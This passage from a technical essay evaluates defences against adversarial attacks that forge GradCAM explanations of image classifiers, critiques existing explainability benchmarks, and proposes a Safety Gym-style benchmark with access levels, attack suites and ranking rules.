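X-PGD-AT failed completely against prediction-preserving attacks only when it had been trained on them. This is probably because these attacks push each picture towards its correct label, so the model trains on pictures that are easier to classify than clean ones. RAR and X-MART, which also learn labels from attacked pictures, had their worst results after the same kind of training. X-TRADES learns labels from clean pictures, and it was the only explanation-aware method that withstood these attacks after training on them.

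Its protection was narrow, though. The X-TRADES models trained on prediction-preserving attacks with the square had a robust accuracy of only 3.0% under the dual attack. An attacker willing to change predictions would make most of them wrong but would almost never produce the square.

Hahnemann and colleagues also tested whether a defence depends on the target explanation. They trained the four explanation-aware methods on dual attacks that highlighted one half of the picture, then tested them on attacks that highlighted the other half. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%, and they conclude that defenders needn't anticipate the target.

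That may be right, but these attacks look weak. Robust accuracy was between 49% and 57%, compared with 26% to 30% when the same methods faced dual attacks with the square as the target. Changing the target shouldn't make predictions nearly twice as robust. The attacks probably put too little weight on the prediction, and they may also have missed better forgeries.

### What the defences cost

The training times that Hahnemann and colleagues give are for one epoch, a single pass through the training pictures. They say so explicitly only for ATEX, but the times for the other methods come from the same measurement. The number of epochs also differs, which changes the comparison:

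| Defence | Time per epoch | Epochs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 91–96 seconds | 10 | About 15 minutes |
| X-TRADES, X-MART, X-PGD-AT, RAR | 589–612 seconds | 10 | About 100 minutes |
| CRC | 120 seconds | 200 | 6.7 hours |
| ATEX | 757 seconds | 200 | 42 hours |

CRC takes about 25 times as long to train in full as ordinary adversarial training. Hahnemann and colleagues describe it as needing only moderately more computation, which is true per epoch. ATEX is slow partly because its code couldn't generate altered pictures on two graphics processors at once, so a better implementation might narrow the gap.

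The training times for the explanation-aware methods are for dual attacks with 200 PGD steps, while the ordinary methods used seven. Training took only about six times as long with about 29 times as many steps, even though each step also computes an explanation. This is probably partly because the explanation-aware methods processed 1,000 pictures at once and the others 128, and larger batches use a graphics processor more efficiently. With equal batches, ordinary adversarial training might have an even larger speed advantage.

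These totals exclude the search for good settings. On the same machine, a search for X-TRADES with 60 trials of three epochs each would take about 29 hours. The complete study took roughly 16,320 hours of processor time on faster hardware.

### Unequal training and tuning

Hahnemann and colleagues gave the explanation-aware methods more tuning than the rest. X-PGD-AT and RAR had 30 trials per search, and X-TRADES and X-MART had 60. The ordinary methods used published settings, as did ATEX and CRC. The settings for ATEX and CRC came from the paper that introduced CRC, which didn't test GradCAM. Better settings might have helped both methods considerably.

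The searches for the explanation-aware methods were also sparse. Sixty trials can't have covered every combination of the chosen values, although the appendix states that they did. X-TRADES has three weights, and five values appear among the selected settings, which makes 125 combinations before counting the learning rate. Many of the selected weights lie at the edge of the range, and two learning rates for X-PGD-AT are 0.1, above the stated maximum of 0.05.

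The amount of training is a more serious problem. The main text describes trials of three epochs, with three more for the best ones, while the appendix gives ten epochs for every method except ATEX and CRC. With 40,000 training pictures and batches of 1,000, three to ten epochs provide 120 to 400 weight updates. The ordinary methods, with batches of 128, got about 3,130. Updates from larger batches are more precise, so the imbalance is smaller than the difference in counts, but the explanation-aware models may not have finished learning.

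A fair comparison would fix the *compute budget*, the total processor time available for tuning and training. At ten epochs per run, ten hours on the machine that Hahnemann and colleagues used for timing would allow 39 runs of PGD-AT, five of X-PGD-AT, one of CRC, or less than a quarter of a run of ATEX. A fixed budget suits a developer who has to pay for the computing. For a researcher who wants to know what each method can achieve, it is better to give every method the same number of trials and train until the results stop improving.

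The authors' own interests are less worrying. Noppel and Wressnegger built the classification of attack goals that the study uses and had used the square target in their own earlier attacks, so they could have favoured attacks they knew well. But they also invented the three extensions and reported that simpler, older methods did better, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely.

### Which conclusions survive

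As trained here, ATEX and CRC clearly left predictions open to attack, and a better attack could only make their results worse. They partly protected explanations, reducing fooling rates from almost 100% to between 22% and 38%. Hahnemann and colleagues rank ATEX above CRC throughout, but CRC's fooling rate under the prediction-preserving attack varied widely among its three models. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 38% ± 55 points, which is too wide to rank the two defences on that measure.

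The finding that ordinary adversarial training protects GradCAM on these networks is also fairly reliable. Some of the attacks used to test this defence were probably too weak, but the fooling rate fell from 99.8% to at most 0.3%, and a somewhat better attack would probably not reverse so large an effect. Adversarial training also required by far the least computation of the defences in the study.

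The claim that explanation-aware training brings little or no benefit is much weaker. Against the prediction-preserving attack with the square, X-TRADES had almost the same fooling rate as TRADES and higher clean accuracy (88.1% compared with 79.8%). X-TRADES is clearly better for a developer who worries only about that attack. In the dual attack with the same target, its clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher than that of TRADES and its robust accuracy 2.3 points lower, so neither method was better on both measures. X-PGD-AT and RAR did badly in some cases, but they were trained with so few updates and such an unhelpful attack that their results are weak evidence of what the methods can do.

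Hahnemann and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that their findings carry over to larger data sets and networks. They tested one data set of small images, one network design and one explanation method.

### The original claims for ATEX and RAR

Tang and colleagues had tested ATEX on small pictures of digits and clothes, using gradient explanations and a softplus network as the baseline. In the strongest untargeted attack on the clothes, the most important pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 70% with ATEX and 48% without it. They report improvements on both of their measures, overlap and rank correlation, although the baseline did better in one of the 24 comparisons. In the 2026 results, too, explanations were harder to forge with ATEX than with no defence. Tang and colleagues also claimed that ATEX makes later adversarial training more effective, which Hahnemann and colleagues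 didn't test.

The results for RAR seem to contradict each other. Chen and colleagues attacked explanations while preserving predictions, and found that RAR did better than ordinary adversarial training on four data sets. On pictures of flowers, the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was 8% with no defence, 56% with ordinary adversarial training and 66% with the better version of RAR. In the 2026 study, RAR had a fooling rate of 98.3% against an attack of the same general kind.

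Differences in training explain much of the contradiction. Chen and colleagues trained their better version on attacks that raised the loss, whereas the RAR models that failed in 2026 were trained on attacks that lowered it. When Hahnemann and colleagues trained RAR on any other kind of attack, its fooling rate against the same prediction-preserving attack was at most 0.5%. The 2026 results therefore cast doubt on RAR's advantage over ordinary adversarial training, at least for GradCAM, but they don't refute the claim that RAR protects explanations.

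### A comparison by another group

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared a different set of defences on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. They measured how far an attack could turn the direction of a gradient explanation, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2. These are their results for ResNet50, a much larger network than ResNet20:

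| Method | Clean accuracy | Sensitivity of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activations added after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

Adversarial training helped here too, but less than several alternatives. This isn't a replication of the 2026 study by Hahnemann and colleagues, because the explanations are different and the adversarial training was weaker. The training here needed only one extra gradient per picture and did not reduce accuracy, whereas PGD-AT computed seven gradients and lowered it by 16 points.

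Mehrpanah and colleagues obtained the result in the last row of the table with the same network and loss as the undefended model, changing only the learning rate, which they set near the point where training becomes unstable. A poorly chosen learning rate in the baseline can therefore make a defence look useful when better ordinary training would have done as much. The methods in Hahnemann and colleagues' study also had different learning rates, so some of the differences between them may have nothing to do with the defences.

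Mehrpanah and colleagues rank the methods by adding up their ranks for accuracy, sensitivity, cost and number of settings. The method they advocate, a higher learning rate, comes first. Smoother activations added after training rank above no defence at all, although the ResNet50 modified this way is no more accurate than chance. A minimum clean accuracy would have excluded it, as a cost limit excludes an unsafe robot in Safety Gym.

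They also tested vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute *attention* weights that determine how strongly each patch influences the others. Some explanation methods display these weights directly. Techniques that stabilised gradient explanations often failed to stabilise attention explanations, and sometimes made them worse. The difference came from how these networks normalise the weights, and it largely disappeared when Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the normalisation and chose a suitable activation function. A defence that works for GradCAM on a small image network may therefore offer little protection for attention explanations of a transformer.

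## Putting together a benchmark for explanation attacks

Hahnemann et al. and Mehrpanah et al. tested different defences against different attacks, using different explanation methods and images, so nobody can combine their results into one ranking. Safe exploration had the same problem before Safety Gym. A benchmark for attacks on explanations could borrow from several benchmarks for explanation methods, but the best-known ones don't include an attacker.

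### XAI-Bench and OpenXAI

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released XAI-Bench, a collection of synthetic data sets. They generated the data themselves because many scores require removing a feature, which means averaging the model's prediction over the values the feature could have had. In real data, researchers can only estimate how likely those values are. XAI-Bench has five measures:

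| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Each feature's weight, and the change in the prediction when only that feature is missing |
| Monotonicity | The order of the weights, and the effect of adding the features one at a time |
| ROAR (remove and retrain) | The model's performance before and after retraining without the top features |
| GT-Shapley | The weights, and the exact values that SHAP approximates |
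| Infidelity | The change in the prediction under random noise, and the change that the weights imply |

(The inequality in the printed formula for monotonicity is reversed, but the text describes the measure correctly.) Infidelity comes closest to an attack because it perturbs the input, though only at random.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish two ways of removing a feature. The first draws replacement values that fit the remaining features, which spreads importance over correlated features, including some that the model doesn't use. The second, which they recommend for explaining why a model denied a loan, treats the removed features as independent of the rest. A security benchmark needs the second method. With the first, an explanation of a lending model that uses only postcodes could include race, and a tester couldn't tell whether the model used race or the explanation method introduced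 it.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, criticise XAI-Bench's data. If the labels depend on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, a model can be accurate by using C and D, and an explanation that correctly identifies C and D would be marked down. Their generator produces data in well-separated clusters, randomly picks a quarter of the features to determine the labels in each cluster, and keeps the features within a cluster independent. They prove that the most accurate possible model relies on exactly the features picked. However, the two models they trained on this data were 82% and 90% accurate, and neither has been shown to be the most accurate possible.

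OpenXAI adds seven real data sets, six explanation methods and a public leaderboard. It has eight measures of faithfulness and three of stability, and compares scores between groups such as men and women. Some faithfulness scores are less informative than they look. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, the reference explanation is the list of weights. Plain gradients are proportional to those weights, so they score 1.00 almost by definition. On credit applications, SHAP shared 0.195 of its top features with the reference, barely more than the 0.149 for random numbers. But SHAP multiplies each weight by how unusual the applicant's value is, so its low score probably reflects a different definition of importance more than an error.

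One of the stability measures is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\ \frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert\,/\,\lVert e_x\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert\,/\,\lVert x\rVert},$$

the largest relative change in the explanation $e$ for a given relative change in the input $x$. The maximum makes it look like a worst case, but Agarwal and colleagues take it over 100 random copies that keep the prediction. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.00001. For $\max(a,b)$ at $a=1.00$ and $b=0.99$, the noise would have to close a gap about 700 times its typical size before the gradient explanation changed. The explanation therefore counts as perfectly stable, although an attacker who may change each input by 0.01 can reverse it.

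### Quantus

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) is a toolkit with more than 30 measures that users can apply to their own models and explanations. Its six groups of measures cover faithfulness, robustness, whether an explanation highlights the expected region, how many features it uses, whether it satisfies certain axioms, and whether it deteriorates when someone scrambles the model's parameters. The scrambling test would be useful in a security benchmark because an explanation that never changes will always fail it.

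Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists robustness measures such as Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate. Hedström and colleagues define robustness as the stability of an explanation when the input changes slightly and the model's output stays about the same. A defence against prediction-preserving attacks has a similar goal, but their description does not include an attacker who searches for the worst change. They also warn that scores can depend heavily on a measure's settings. For example, the value that replaces a removed pixel can affect how explanation methods rank.

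### The 2024 proposal and later attempts

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no established benchmark for attacks on explanations existed, and set out to provide one. They used 189 ImageNet pictures, one undefended network and three explanation methods. An image-segmentation model outlined the object in each picture, and the outline served as the correct explanation. They then attacked the pictures with a one-step gradient attack (FGSM) and a ten-step one (BIM), and measured the overlap between the outline and the most important 15% of pixels:

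| | Accuracy | GradCAM overlap | SmoothGrad overlap | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.94% | 34.66% | 19.83% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 58.73% | 33.67% | 19.63% | 24.57% |
| BIM | 45.50% | 32.75% | 19.46% | 24.63% |

Nur and Sadat conclude that the explanation methods and measures they combined can't reveal an attack. A simpler reason for the small differences is that neither attack was designed to change the explanation. The attacks were also weak, leaving an undefended network with almost half its accuracy.

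The measure also has problems. Overlap is the area shared by the heat map and the object's outline, divided by their combined area. It can stay the same when the map moves from a dog's head to its tail, even though the two maps have no pixel in common. It can also be low for a map entirely inside the outline. If the dog fills 45% of the picture and the map covers 15%, the score is only 33%. Nur and Sadat acknowledge that they used too few attacks, measures and pictures for a complete benchmark, and they tested no defences, so their paper is mainly useful for showing that a benchmark is needed.

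Later work fills parts of the gap. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) includes an attacker. It trains biased models on three network traffic datasets, disguises them much as Slack and colleagues did, and checks whether the biased feature still appears among the top three features. However, it aims to show that the attack is possible, not to rank defences.

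*DiffGradCAM* (2025) introduces SHAM, an attack that manipulates GradCAM by changing how a model is trained, and a variant of GradCAM that resists the attack. The variant explains the difference between the correct class's score and the average score of the other classes. Its resistance to an attack from the same paper is weak evidence of robustness until somebody else attacks the variant.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures robustness and fidelity on the same data and merges them into a single Trust Score. Measuring both is right, but merging them is risky because, if the score were a plain average, a constant explanation with a robustness of 1 and a fidelity of 0 would tie with one that scored 0.5 on each.

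The study by Hahnemann and colleagues is closer to a real benchmark than any of these, despite its narrow scope.

### Carrying Safety Gym's design over

What follows is a proposal. Nobody has built this benchmark, and a pilot study might well change its numbers. Most parts of Safety Gym have a counterpart:

| Safety Gym | Benchmark for explanation attacks |
|---|---|
| Environment: a robot, a task and objects | A data set, a model and an explanation method |
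| Level of difficulty | The attacker's access and budget |
| Cost limit | Caps on lost clean accuracy and on explanation shift |
| Return | Resistance to attack |
| PPO trained on reward alone | An undefended model and ordinary adversarial training |
| Cost rate | None |

This benchmark limits the loss of usefulness and then compares how well the defences withstand attack. Safety Gym does the reverse, limiting harm and then comparing how useful the agents are. One reason for the difference is that testers can measure clean accuracy and explanation shift reliably on ordinary pictures, but a measured fooling rate may rise when somebody finds a better attack. A label such as "meets the 5% fooling limit" would therefore suggest a guarantee that no test can give. The limits on lost usefulness also exclude constant explanations, the counterpart of the robot with its motors unplugged, before the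 ranking starts.

The analogy fails in three ways. Safety Gym's layouts are random rather than chosen by an opponent, so its testers don't have to worry about a weak attack. In a benchmark for explanation attacks, a fooling rate of 5% measured on 10,000 test pictures would have a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points, but the error from a weak attack can be hundreds of times as large, as Hahnemann and colleagues showed by comparing attack losses.

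An average cost also doesn't measure the worst case. A fooling rate combines the two, because the attacker looks for the worst change to each picture and the tester averages the results over pictures. That average is relevant to an attacker who has to use a particular picture. But a malware author who can prepare 100 versions of an app needs only one to succeed, and if each has an independent 1% chance, she has a 63% chance of succeeding.

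Safety Gym's cost rate has no direct counterpart here. A developer trains the defence before anybody attacks it, so explanations fooled during adversarial training harm nobody. A benchmark should report the computing time used in training, but this doesn't measure safety. The cost rate would apply better to a model that keeps learning from its users' data, because an attacker could do damage during training.

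### Pictures with a planted cue

The main data set in this proposal consists of small photographs, each with an 8-by-8-pixel patch in a random place. The patch shows one of ten bold patterns, and the pattern alone determines the correct label. The organisers choose the photograph at random, so the rest of the picture contains no information about the label.

This avoids the difficulty with C and D. A model that ignores the patch can't get more than about 10% right in the long run, so a model with 80% accuracy must be using the patch, even if it is far from optimal. The approach resembles a unit test in software, which checks one known behaviour at a time. *XAI-Units* (2025) applies unit tests to explanation methods more generally.

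The score is the share of total importance that falls on the patch. The patch covers 6.25% of a 32-by-32-pixel picture, so a map that gives every pixel equal importance scores 6.25%. The benchmark should also include random explanations as a baseline. Clark, Wilming and Dox (2024) report that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines in *EXACT*, a platform whose data sets include correct explanations.

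Experiments by Noppel suggest that the test suits some explanation methods better than others. He planted a trigger in the training pictures so that any picture with the trigger got a label he chose. With a cut-off at half the maximum importance, GradCAM's maps covered 95% of the trigger on average, while plain gradients covered 2%. A low score for plain gradients on a clean picture would therefore not be evidence of an attack.

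Planted cues are artificial, so a defence could do well on them but badly on real pictures. The second data set is therefore CIFAR-10, which allows comparison with the 2026 results. CIFAR-10 may favour one baseline, adversarial training, which Mehrpanah and colleagues found particularly effective there compared with larger data sets. A later version should add larger photographs.

### Access levels and attacks

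Every attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The three access levels differ in what she knows:

| Level | What the attacker knows | What she may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The predictions and explanations that the system returns | Send 1,000 queries per picture |
| 2 | Also the training data, the network design and the defence | Train copies, attack those, and send 1,000 queries |
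| 3 | Everything, including the weights | Take 500 gradient steps from each of five starting points |

Each level of attacker knowledge includes the attacks from the levels below, so knowing more can never lower an attacker's score. Attackers who tamper with the model, as in *DiffGradCAM*, need a separate competition, because the model's owner can't be both the attacker and the defender.

Results at level 1 or 2 are easy to misread. Noppel tested whether pictures altered to attack one network also work on others trained in the same way. The GradCAM map's average squared distance from the target was 0.056 on the network the picture was optimised for and 0.273 on the others, barely closer than the 0.286 of unaltered pictures. An undefended network therefore looks robust against this attack at level 2, and a defence deserves no credit for matching it. Attacks can still succeed at level 1. Pesce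 and Wei changed explanations a lot without seeing any weights, though they accepted any different explanation, which is easier than reaching a chosen one.

The fixed attack suite covers three goals: forging the map while keeping the label, changing the label while keeping the map, and changing the label while forging the map. For each goal, it contains:

- a gradient attack that aims at the most likely wrong class if the label has to change
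- the same attack on a smoothed copy of the network
- a version that spends its first 100 steps on the explanation alone, as Noppel's attack does
- a random search that uses no gradients
- random noise of the same size

A picture counts as broken if any of these achieves the whole goal. The targets are a square and the genuine map of another picture. On the planted pictures, the attacker also tries to move the highlight away from the patch.

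A three-month open round follows, in which anyone may attack the published models. Participants submit altered pictures. The organisers check that the changes stay within the limit and compute the label and the map, so they don't need to rerun or understand the attack. For each picture, they combine the successes of different participants, and they show the result next to the score from the fixed suite, as RobustBench does for predictions.

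### Budgets, runs and required reports

Every defence gets 30 trial runs to find its settings, then five training runs with seeds the organisers fix in advance. Every attack gets 200 trials for each defence. Noppel also used 200 trials, but he tuned on 2,048 of the pictures he later tested on. A benchmark should use separate pictures for tuning and testing.

For each defence, the organisers publish:

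- clean accuracy, compared with the same network without a defence
- explanation shift by squared error and by correlation
- the distance from each explanation to the target before and after the attack
- success rates for every goal and access level, at three thresholds for a convincing forgery
- success rates for different numbers of steps and different limits on the change, up to 128 levels
- results for each of the five training runs, with confidence intervals
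- all computing time, including failed trials

### The ranking rule

A defence enters the ranking only if it meets three conditions. It may lose at most 15 percentage points of clean accuracy. On the photographs, its explanation shift may be at most half that of the best constant map. On the planted pictures, its share of importance on the patch must be at least three quarters of the undefended model's.

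The best constant map is the average of all the original explanations, because it has the smallest mean squared distance from them of any single map. A fixed cap on the shift would be less safe, because if almost every photograph had its object in the centre, the average map would be close to most of the originals and its shift might fall below the cap.

The planted pictures have no cap on explanation shift because they allow a better test, which is how much importance the maps put on the patch. If a defended model's maps differ from the original ones but put more importance on the patch, they have improved, and a cap would penalise that improvement.

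The cap on accuracy loss is a judgement, like Safety Gym's cost limit, and it can decide which kind of defence wins. In the results of Hahnemann and colleagues, a cap of 5 points would admit ATEX and the most accurate versions of X-TRADES and RAR, but no ordinary adversarial training. A cap of 15 points would also admit TRADES, which lost 12.1 points, but narrowly exclude PGD-AT, which lost 15.8. The organisers should therefore publish the full results so that users can apply their own cap.

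Among the remaining defences, one dominates another if the attacker succeeds less often on at least one of the three goals and no more often on the others. This comparison uses level 3, and differences count only if they exceed the variation between training runs. Accuracy within the cap doesn't affect the rank.

### Three invented defences

Defence A is a form of explanation-aware adversarial training. Defence B always gives the same heat map. Defence C hides its gradients. Suppose the best constant map has a shift of 0.10, which puts the cap at 0.05. The undefended model places 60% of the importance on the patch, so the minimum is 45%. All the numbers in the table are made up, including those for the two baselines:

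| Model | Lost accuracy (points) | Shift | Importance on patch | Forged map, same label | Same map, wrong label | Forged map, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 60% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 12 | 0.04 | 57% | 3% | 66% | 1% |
| A | 8 | 0.03 | 58% | 1% | 75% | 1% |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 6% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C, fixed suite | 3 | 0.02 | 59% | 1% | 40% | 0% |
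| C, after the open round | 3 | 0.02 | 59% | 90% | 96% | 88% |

The last three columns show how often the attacker succeeds, so low values are good for the defence.

B fails two of the caps, so it isn't ranked. Without the caps, no other model would dominate B, because its map never changes and an attacker can't forge it. The "same map, wrong label" column shows that B gives its users little protection, since an attacker only has to change the label.

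After the fixed suite, C dominates every other model in the ranking. In the open round, an attacker replaces the step that hides C's gradients with a smooth substitute, and attacks then succeed against C almost as often as against the undefended model. If the open attacks barely affect the other models, A and ordinary adversarial training now share first place, because neither dominates the other. A's maps are harder to forge, but attackers more often succeed in making A give a wrong label while leaving the map unchanged. A developer who worries mainly about forged maps would choose A, which also loses less accuracy.

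C still ranks above the undefended model because it is slightly harder to attack. This ranking is technically correct but overstates C's value, since a user loses 3 points of accuracy for almost no protection. Readers need the full table to see this tradeoff.

### Keeping the benchmark useful

Once the attack suite is public, developers will tune their defences against it, often without meaning to cheat. A developer who tries 30 versions and submits the one with the best score has selected for weaknesses in the attacks. Testing on withheld pictures can reveal that a defence has adapted to the public pictures, but not that it has adapted to the attacks, because the same attacks would fail on new pictures too.

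The organisers should therefore withhold some attacks and target maps as well. Each year they could run the secret attacks on all current defences, then publish those attacks and write new ones. If a defence did much better on the public part of the suite than on the secret part, that would suggest its developers had fitted it to the public part. New target maps are easy to draw, but each needs another round of human annotation. The planted pictures are the easiest part to renew, since a generator with a secret seed can produce as many as needed.

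Broken defences should leave the main ranking but stay in the archive, with the attack that broke them. They are useful for checking new attacks. If a supposedly strong attack can't beat C, it probably has the same problem with hidden gradients as the fixed suite.

Adding an explanation method takes more work than adding a robot to Safety Gym, because a new method needs its own thresholds and reference explanations, and an attack that can compute useful gradients through it. A method closely related to an existing one is easier to add. *DiffGradCAM* reports that, when there is no attack, its average-based variant produces the same maps as GradCAM, so the variant could probably use GradCAM's thresholds. Each larger change should start a new numbered version of the benchmark, with all current defences retested, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

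### The price in computing time

Tuning the attacks would take most of the computing time. Tuning one attack over 200 trials of 2,048 pictures each means attacking 409,600 pictures, about 41 times as many as in a final test on 10,000. The training times that Hahnemann and colleagues measured for X-PGD-AT imply roughly 13,000 attack steps per second on their machine. At that speed, a gradient attack with 500 steps would take a little over four hours to tune and six minutes to run in the final test.

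With three goals, two data sets and five training runs, one gradient attack from a single starting point would take about 133 hours per defence. Tuning on only one of the five training runs and reusing the settings for the others would cut this to about 29 hours. The settings may suit that run better than the others, so the organisers should tune separately for any defence that ranks near the top. Tuning on 500 pictures instead of 2,048 would cut the remaining tuning time by about three quarters, and the estimated success rates would still have a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points.

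The other attacks in the suite and the extra starting points multiply these figures, but a university group could still run the benchmark on small pictures. For larger photographs, a standard ImageNet network such as ResNet50 needs roughly 100 times as much computation per picture as the small network in these estimates, which would turn 29 hours into about four months. The organisers would probably have to run the complete suite on large pictures only for defences that had already done well on small ones. This could wrongly exclude a defence that works only on large pictures, so the organisers should leave a few places for developers who can show early results of their own.
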